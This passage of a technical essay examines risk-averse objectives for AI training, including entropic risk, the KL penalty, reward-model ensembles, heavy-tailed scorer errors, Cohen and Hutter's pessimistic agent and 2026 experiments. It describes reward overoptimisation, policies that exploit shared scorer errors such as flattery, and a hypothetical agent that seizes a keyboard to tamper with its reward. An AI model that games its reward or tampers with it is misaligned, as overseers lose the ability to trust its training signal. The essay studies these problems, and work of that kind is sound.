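\end{aligned}$$

Here π is the policy, x a prompt and y an answer. Q is a distribution of prompts, p gives the probabilities of moving between states, and r′ is an alternative reward function. As before, a penalty that takes only the values zero and infinity corresponds to a coherent measure, and other penalties correspond to convex ones.

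Uncertainty about the data leads to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If Q can make any prompt at most 20 times as likely, the objective is the average reward on the worst 5% of prompts, which is expected shortfall (ES) with the sign reversed. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that averages over the worst fraction of sampled answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains a separate harm score using a larger family of coherent, law-invariant measures. These methods guard against bad answers that the scorer rates as bad, but a harmful answer that it rates highly does not count among the worst 5%.

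For agents that act over many steps, designers can account for uncertainty about the environment by using a robust Markov decision process or by applying a coherent measure at every step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study how many simulated steps an agent needs to learn a nearly optimal policy with the second approach. For ES, the number grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so going from the worst 10% of cases to the worst 5% roughly quadruples it. For some measures, no number of samples gives a guarantee. The largest possible loss is one of them, since a disaster may be too rare to appear in any given sample.

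### Three reward models

Uncertainty about the reward is the problem behind overoptimisation. One way to represent it is to train several reward models and treat each as a possible state of the world. Suppose three models, given equal weight, score the outputs A, B and C. The entropic value of an output with scores r₁, r₂ and r₃ is

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\Big(\frac{e^{-\theta r_1}+e^{-\theta r_2}+e^{-\theta r_3}}{3}\Big).$$

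| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Entropic value, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | −3 | 5.0 | −3 | 3.3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11.7 | 11 | 11.7 |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher minimum. B also has the higher entropic value, because the worst-case weighting for A puts 62% of the weight on model 3. If θ is below about 0.08, A has the higher entropic value instead. The scores alone don't show which choice is right, because model 3 may have detected a harm that the others missed, or it may just be noisy.

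Suppose C is a flattering but false answer whose true value is −20. The people who made the comparisons liked flattery, so all three models learned to score it highly. Every rule in the table ranks C first. Any other coherent or convex measure over these three models would do the same, because C scores at least 3 higher than A and B under every model, and monotonicity and cash additivity then require it to rank first. The mortgage lender had the same problem, because its model ruled out a nationwide fall in house prices.

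The designer must also decide whether to choose the worst reward model once for the whole policy or separately for each answer. Suppose a policy gives two answers, one scoring 9, 9 and −3 under three reward models and the other −3, 9 and 9. If the worst model can differ between answers, the average worst score is −3. If the same model must score both, the worst average is 3. As with the van's bridge and tunnel, taking the minimum separately is easier to compute but combines errors that no single model makes together.

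### The identity behind the KL penalty

The standard safeguard in RLHF needs only one reward model. Training starts from a policy π₀ and maximises

$$J(\pi)=E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where KL is the relative entropy of the new policy from the starting one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge reliably.

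The exponential tilting that gave the worst model for the entropic risk measure also gives the best policy for a given prompt, with e^{r/β} as the factor for each answer:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

As in that derivation, J(π) equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), which is largest when π equals π\*, so

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)=\beta\log E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

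*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π\* as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The optimal value of the KL-penalised objective has the same formula as the entropic risk measure, with θ = 1/β and the reward in place of the loss. However, the risk measure imagines an opponent who shifts probability towards large losses, whereas the optimiser in training shifts it towards high rewards. In terms of the loss L = −r, this is an entropic measure with a negative θ, which is risk-seeking. If rewards under π₀ are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the optimal value is μ + σ²/(2β), so extra noise in the reward model makes the result look better. The KL-penalised objective is therefore not by itself a worst case over rewards.

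Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example in which training on a scorer that looks accurate produces mostly bad outputs. Good outputs have a true reward of 0, and the scorer gets them right. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the scorer gives them a positive score, here 1. If the starting policy produces bad outputs 1% of the time, the scorer's average squared error is only 0.04. Yet training raises the share of bad outputs to 60% with β = 0.2 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

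Checking more of the starting policy's outputs is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct bad outputs, and each expert label corrects the reward model's score for only the output it covers. With β = 0.1, a theorem in the paper implies that even after 180,000 labels on the starting policy's outputs, at least 70% of the trained policy's outputs would probably still be bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead select outputs for labeling that the trained policy would be likely to produce under some plausible correction of the reward model. About 20,000 labels would then correct all the errors with 95% probability. These labels add information the reward model lacked, which reweighting its existing scores cannot do.

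### The opponent in the penalty

There is still a sense in which the KL penalty protects against a wrong reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that for any policy π,

$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta}\;E_\pi[r-\Delta]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

An imagined opponent subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each answer y, within a limit that depends on β and π₀. The worst choice for the policy is Δ = β log(π/π₀), which cuts the reward of answers that training has made more likely and raises the reward of answers it has made less likely. If the true reward is one the opponent could have chosen, the policy's true expected reward is at least J(π).

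In the example with β = 0.2, training makes bad outputs 60 times as likely. The opponent therefore cuts the reward of bad outputs by 0.2 × log 60, or 0.82, and raises the reward of good outputs by 0.18. Both then have a reward of 0.18, which is also the optimal value of J. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the best policy always leaves the agent indifferent between the outputs it uses, because their rewards are equal after the opponent's changes.

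The opponent in this example cannot choose the true reward. It would have to cut the reward of bad outputs by 2 and leave good ones unchanged, but the limit requires every cut to come with an increase elsewhere. This holds for every value of β, so the penalty gives no direct guarantee against a reward model that overrates some answers and scores the rest correctly.

A weaker guarantee does hold for any overrating Δ, meaning the reward model's score minus the true reward:

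$$E_\pi[\Delta]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\beta\log E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

The last term is the entropic risk of the scoring error under the starting policy. With β = 0.2, the bound in the example is 1.5, and the trained policy's actual average overrating is 1.2. Wang and colleagues use a version of this inequality to decide how much reward error to allow for. They assume larger errors as the policy moves away from the starting policy, instead of penalising KL.

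### When rare errors are too large

The bound is useless if the entropic risk of the error is infinite, as it is for any heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such an error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it.

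Suppose that under the starting policy, the probability of a scoring error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. An error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 to its average score, and its KL divergence is 0.15. A policy that raises the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. Making the errors larger and rarer reduces the penalty further. The KL penalty therefore cannot stop the score from growing without limit, whatever the value of β.

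Light-tailed errors are less harmful if they are independent of true quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the best policy raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in the score comes from true quality. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, reducing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

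Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Even where a policy could score highly at a small KL divergence, training may not find it. But they expect some future reward signals to have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

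Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation, which light tails don't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. For example, quality might follow a standard normal distribution, with large scoring errors only for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers would then be middling, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

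One remedy for heavy tails is to cap the reward, but this hides real differences in stakes. If a stock-trading agent's rewards are capped, all losses beyond the cap count the same. Another remedy is a stricter penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergences, which penalise powers of π/π₀. They prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 when errors above a million replace those above 1,000, while the KL divergence falls. Kruse and colleagues had similarly matched the penalty to the tail for financial losses.

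### Rewards are not money

In finance, cash additivity relies on a dollar having the same value in every scenario. Reward models have no common unit or zero, because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of model 3's scores for the prompt would leave its predictions about human choices unchanged, but A would score 9, 9 and 7 and B would score 4, 4 and 13. A would then rank above B by the minimum and the entropic value, instead of below it. By the mean, A would rank above B either way. A worst case over reward models therefore needs a shared zero, which the comparison data do not provide.

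The entropic ranking also depends on the unit of the scores. If developers divided every score by 10 and kept θ at 0.1, the entropic value would favour A instead of B. A coherent measure avoids this problem through positive homogeneity. That axiom is easier to defend here than in finance because the unit is arbitrary.

Some training methods rescale scores separately for each prompt. GRPO, a common one, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 9 and −3 then have the same effect as scores of 0.9 and −0.3. A risk measure applied after this step no longer reflects whether a bad answer to a given prompt would be disastrous or would hardly matter.

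Comparing policies within each reward model removes the effect of where that model sets its zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) defines risk as the probability of doing worse than a reference policy under the true reward. Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case regret, the gap between a policy and the best one under the same reward function. In the example, if only A and B are available, A has a regret of 6 under model 3, and B has a regret of 5 under the other two. Choosing A 45% of the time reduces the worst regret to 2.7. Adding 10 to all of model 3's scores changes none of these numbers.

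Minimizing worst-case regret also makes better use of the reward model's ranking than maximizing worst-case reward. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 5, 4 and 0, and its errors could total up to 3. The policy that maximizes worst-case reward uses the first two answers equally often, although one has a higher score. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret uses the best answer two thirds of the time and the second-best one third. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, maximizing worst-case reward did worse than training without it.

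Subadditivity is harder to interpret for rewards than for financial positions. A bank that holds two bonds can use the gain on one to cover the loss on the other. But a policy that switches between two answers gives each user only one of them, and a good answer to one user does not compensate another who receives a harmful one. Deciding whether the training objective should let good answers offset harmful ones requires a judgement about people's interests that does not follow from the axioms.

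The largest difference is that a bank can make a risky position acceptable by holding more capital. If an AI system's policy has a risk of 30, adding 30 to its scores doesn't protect anyone. Designers can use the risk figure only to compare policies or set a limit. To reduce the harm, they have to restrict what the system does, for example by having it refuse a request or ask a person to decide.

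### The pessimistic agent

A designer could try to catch an answer like C by adding a reward model that gives it a very low score. But if nobody knows which answers the existing models overrate, the set needs such a model for every unfamiliar answer, which makes all unfamiliar answers look equally terrible. In Wang and colleagues' method, a very large allowance for error pushes the policy towards choosing at random among all possible responses, most of which would be gibberish for a language model.

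*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the agent the safer option of asking a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share b of its belief, such as 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst case among them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and if every policy has a worst case of 0, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also asks the mentor when it estimates, by random sampling, that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

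The safety result concerns events that have never happened, including disasters the designers did not think of. For each such event, there is a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. Observations before the event therefore cannot count against this model relative to the true one. If b is high enough, the set includes this model, so any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

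Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − b)/(cw), where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the zero-reward model relative to it. If w is 10% and c is one in a thousand, b must be 99.9999% to bring this bound down to 1%. The agent then has to account for any model whose weight exceeds one in a million.

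The same argument applies to good events. A medical agent would have as much reason to avoid the first cure for a disease as the first release of a poison, if the set included zero-reward models for both. Cohen and Hutter prove that with high probability an unprecedented event is of no use to the agent. The worst-case rule also doesn't make the agent ask for help, because when every action has a worst case of zero, all of them are tied, including the disastrous ones. The agent is safe because its designers added a separate rule for deferring to a mentor they trust not to cause the disaster.

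The probability that the agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero over time, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models and that the rewards it actually receives stay above a fixed positive level. They don't establish how long the agent will take, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

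Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose a person in an office types in the rewards. The agent's past experience fits both a model in which reward is whatever number someone types and one in which reward is the person's satisfaction. An agent that maximises average reward might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from this in the worst case, since the person would not be satisfied. The argument works only if the satisfaction model has enough weight for the agent to keep it.

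## What have experiments with risk-averse AI training found?

Researchers tried worst-case training on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, years before they applied it to language models. The early results were mostly discouraging, for reasons that also affect the newer experiments.

### Reweighting the training data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually minimises the worst-case loss over reweightings of the training examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classifiers this tends to give the same result as ordinary training.

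The reason is that a classification is either right or wrong. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the mistakes, so the worst-case error rate depends only on their number. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 3% of examples and another on 4%, and the reweighting can multiply an example's weight by up to 20. Their worst-case error rates are 60% and 80%, so the ranking stays the same. Developers train on a smoother loss because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, DRO then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not make its error rate more robust.

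They concluded that the scenario set was too flexible and recommended adding assumptions about how the data might change. Group DRO makes one such assumption. The designer divides the data into groups, and training minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of a group that makes up 95% of the data and on 40% of the remaining 5%. Its overall error rate is 2.95%, lower than that of a classifier that errs on 4% of each group. The second classifier is better by group DRO's criterion, because its worst group error rate is 4% instead of 40%.

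Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that even group DRO fails for large neural networks without regularisation. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, so the loss in every group falls to zero and group DRO has no worst-group loss left to reduce. The errors appear only on new data. When they added a strong penalty on large parameters, or stopped training early, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Portfolios chosen to minimise expected shortfall (ES) likewise work only with regularisation.

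Designers often don't know the groups in advance. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, applied DRO without predefined groups to large real datasets and found that it performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable. They traced this to outliers. In the earlier list of 100 losses, a single extreme value multiplied the ES by eleven. If such a loss comes from a wrong label, training on the worst 5% mostly means trying to fit that label.

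Their remedy was to discard the worst-fitting examples before taking the worst case. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), DORO repeats this filtering at every model update. Dropping the outlier from the list of losses lowers the ES from 220 to about 13. Zhai and colleagues report better and more stable results, but the filter, like value-at-risk (VaR), cannot distinguish a wrong label from a real disaster. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail on a task as simple as estimating an average from contaminated data.

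### Several reward models

Reweighting training examples does not correct a reward model that scores them wrongly. A common defence is to use an ensemble of several reward models. Developers combine the models' scores by taking the average or, more conservatively, the minimum or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles, including the conservative ones, reduce overoptimisation. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also found a benefit, but training could still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble shared. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before being trained on human comparisons.

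Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. For a panel of four they measured an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reward models would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

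Disagreement among the models does not measure the error they share. If an answer's true quality were 5 points lower and every model's error 5 points higher, all the scores would stay the same. No rule that uses only the scores, such as taking their average or minimum, can therefore distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab also tested the rules on school maths problems, whose answers can be checked. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, five reward models scored them, and each rule chose the answer with the highest combined score. The counts below were calculated from the shares Afrin and Shihab report.

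| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems with a correct answer chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

Across all possible panels, five models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But pessimism had no measurable benefit over averaging, as the results for the minimum and the average differed by a single problem. The test was also a weak way to compare the rules, because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct.

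### Whose tail?

In 2026 several groups applied risk measures directly to language models to prevent rare bad outcomes, but they defined those outcomes differently.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* calculates the ES over a policy's worst answers to each prompt separately, then averages the results over prompts. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 100 and any other answer has a loss of 0. If every prompt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the ES over the worst 10% of answers is 10 for every prompt. But if one prompt in 100 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average of the separate figures is only 1. This equals the plain average loss, so the method gives that prompt no extra weight. Pooling the answers to all prompts before calculating the ES would give 10 in both cases.

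*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* does pool them. It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then limits the average cost. The new method compares the policy's cost distribution with the starting model's, quantile by quantile, and requires the weighted reductions to add up to a fixed amount. Putting all the weight on the highest costs controls ES, while equal weights control the average.

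However, only reductions count toward the requirement. With equal weights, a policy that lowered the lowest 90% of costs by 12 and raised the highest 10% by 50 would meet a requirement of 10, because 90% of 12 is 10.8. According to the paper, such increases typically fade as training proceeds, but the constraint allows them.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of training without a reward model. A preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to another, and the policy learns to beat an opponent, usually a copy of itself. Normally the policy maximises its average chance of winning. The paper instead applies ES or the entropic measure to that chance, with the opponent's answers as the source of uncertainty, so the policy learns to do well against the opponent's strongest answers. Because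 convex risk measures satisfy cash additivity, training one policy against itself is still enough, which avoids having to train a second large language model.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged. When the policy responds to a prompt, it generates several candidate answers, and DARC chooses the one whose ratings have the highest entropic value. As in the earlier example with three reward models, an answer with consistent ratings can therefore be chosen over one with a higher average rating.

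Few developers can collect several human ratings for every candidate answer. DARC instead rewrites each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score varies across the versions. An extension combines three reward models and gives more weight to whichever scores the answer lowest.

| Method | When it acts | Tail it controls |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* | training | sampled answers to each prompt |
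| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | training | answers pooled over all prompts |
| Horwitz and colleagues | training | the opponent's answers |
| Zou and colleagues, main method | answering | human raters, or rewrites of the answer |
| Zou and colleagues, extension | answering | reward models as well |

Only the extension in the last row treats the choice of reward model as uncertain. The first two methods treat their scorer's ratings of bad answers as correct. A spread of human ratings reflects differences in what people want, which is a separate problem from a model being wrong about what all of them want. Rewriting answers can reveal that a reward model reacts to superficial wording. But Zou and colleagues warn that it may miss a flaw if the rewrites keep the feature the reward model wrongly favours. For example, a flattering answer may still be flattering after a rewrite.

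### Better tails, sometimes at a price

Risk aversion should improve the worst outcomes but lower the average somewhat. The main experiments in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* show how this varies between tasks, although they use a language model with only 70 million parameters. The table compares policies trained on the worst 10% of answers with policies trained on the worst 90%. Higher scores are better.

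| Trained on | Positive film reviews: worst 20% | Worst 80% | Safe answers: worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of answers | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Worst 90% of answers | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Training that concentrated on the worst answers more than doubled the film review score in the tail but lowered it near the average. For safety, it improved both. The safety result is more trustworthy because the standard deviation across five training runs was only about 0.2. For reviews it was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.79 could be due to chance. The review scores in the bottom row also cannot come from one set of answers. If the worst fifth averages 0.29 and the worst four fifths average 0.89, the answers in between must average 1.09, which is impossible because the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

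The method is mainly meant for convenience, since it trains one policy and lets the user choose the tail fraction afterwards. At fractions not covered in training, this policy performed nearly as well as policies trained separately for each one, and training took only about 8% longer. The main comparison does not include a policy that maximises the plain average, so it does not show what a developer would gain or lose by adopting risk aversion.

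*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* does have such a baseline, the original Safe RLHF, which limits average cost. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the baseline gave safe answers to 93% of test prompts according to the cost model, and the version with ES weights reached 97%. These percentages alone are weak evidence about the tail, because when each answer is classed only as safe or unsafe, a measure such as ES can only rank policies by their share of unsafe answers. DRO failed to change classifiers for the same reason.

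The cost scores are more informative because they also reflect how harmful an answer is. The version with ES weights had a lower ES of cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, which is an expected trade-off. It was also less helpful according to the reward model. Four of the seven weightings matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness, including three that give more weight to higher costs without ignoring lower ones. The version that targeted VaR did badly. It did not reduce the VaR of cost relative to Safe RLHF, and its share of safe answers was 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs.

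Horwitz and colleagues claim "robustness without a performance tax". Their policy wins on a prompt only if a language model rates its answer better than the opponent's and a cost model rates it safer. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst eighth of four kinds of prompts.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
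| Average chance of winning | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, setting 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, setting 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| ES, worst quarter | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| ES, worst eighth | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

One of the four risk-averse objectives beats the average objective on every kind of prompt. The other three do better on the first two kinds and slightly worse on the prompts about harm, where protection matters most. The differences are hard to separate from noise, because the worst eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen, and the reported spreads range from 5 to 12 points. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results also exaggerates the advantage of the one chosen. A fairer comparison may come from a second training algorithm, for which Horwitz and colleagues tried just one entropic setting. That setting beat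 the average objective under the same algorithm on all four kinds of prompt, by 2 to 9 points.

Risk-averse training seems to reduce average performance only slightly. Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in how often the judge preferred the risk-averse policies, and the rate of safer answers rose by 1 to 3 points. Those policies also gave less varied answers, which is useful for safety but may be unwelcome in creative work. Group DRO, with groups based on the severity of harm, did better than average-based training on the prompts about harm but still trailed the best game-based policies by a few points.

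### What other judges found

A policy can receive better safety scores from the scorer used in its training without being safer. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* therefore includes a test on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model not used in training, compared each new version with the original Safe RLHF. Many comparisons ended in a tie.

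| Weights on costs | Safe answers, training cost model | Wins against Safe RLHF, outside judge | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| VaR | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| ES | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| Wang transform | 96% | 25% | 26% |

The two scorers ranked the versions differently. The VaR version had the lowest share of safe answers according to the cost model, but won more often than it lost under the outside judge. The ES version had the highest share, but its lead of about 4 points on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs. Only the power weighting had a lead that clearly exceeded that variation. Every version easily beat the starting model, but so did Safe RLHF. Most of the improvement therefore came from limiting harm at all, and the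 choice of risk measure made little difference to the outside judge's results.

An outside judge can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of their ensembles. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an answer that one model scored highly tended to get a lower score from the other. A result from a single AI judge is therefore weak evidence when nobody can verify the answers.

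The best evidence from human raters comes from Zou and colleagues, who divided the raters into two groups. Each method chose answers using one group's ratings, and the other group's ratings measured the result. The table compares the most successful version of DARC with simply choosing the answer that has the highest average score. This version of DARC first finds the candidates whose entropic values are close to the best, then picks the one with the least disagreement.

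| Human ratings | Highest average | DARC |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all prompts | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Average, worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |
| Average, prompts with the most disagreement | 7.62 | 8.34 |

DARC improved the average as well as the tail, which is surprising for a cautious rule. If every candidate's true average rating were known, no rule could achieve a better average than choosing the highest. But a few ratings give only a rough estimate, especially when raters disagree, so the candidate with the highest estimated average is often one whose raters happened to be generous. Zou and colleagues show that avoiding candidates with widely spread ratings partly corrects for this. The human result therefore supports caution about estimation error more than it supports a particular attitude to risk.

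The gains were largest on the prompts where people disagreed most. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, DARC beat the ordinary choice on 11 prompts, lost on 9 and tied on 80. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it won on 51, lost on 4 and tied on 45. When reward models did the scoring, the average score fell slightly instead of rising. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark, the average went from 4.53 to 4.46, while the variation between rewritten versions fell from 6.50 to 5.29.

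Rewriting was a useful but imperfect substitute for human raters. The spread of scores between rewrites had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average score and answer length. The method identified 64 of the 100 prompts on which people disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

Of these methods, the extension with three reward models comes closest to hedging against a wrong reward. Out of 500 prompts, its best version beat the ordinary choice on 296, tied on 168 and lost on 36. But the same three reward models both selected and judged the answers, so a good result shows that the method found answers all three rate highly, even if they have faults that all three fail to detect. DARC also rescales each model's scores separately for every prompt, which loses the same information about stakes as GRPO's rescaling does.

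### Shared errors and stronger optimisation

None of these experiments plants a known error in every scorer and then tests whether a risk-averse objective resists it. In theory it would not, as the earlier example of a flattering answer showed. An experiment could still measure how often training finds answers that exploit a shared error, and whether pessimism delays their discovery or steers training towards them. Minimising disagreement among the scorers could make the problem worse, because an error they all share produces no disagreement.

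The experiments also provide little evidence about prolonged optimisation. None of the results above tests whether, under a risk-averse objective, true quality peaks later or falls more gently during the kind of training in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers is a much weaker search than continuing to train a policy.

Afrin and Shihab prove that if the scoring errors have light tails, the average amount by which the chosen answer's score overstates its quality grows no faster than the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates. Going from 32 candidates to a million would only double the bound. But the errors must stay equally well behaved as the search adapts to the scores, and this can fail when a policy keeps learning from its scorer.

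Checking the conditions for a guarantee also takes far more data than these studies had. Afrin and Shihab derived a version of the guarantee that needs only bounded errors and a measurement of their variance, and tested it on 80 pairs of answers to the maths problems. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculate that a useful margin would require about 100,000 pairs, even on a task where anyone can check the answers.
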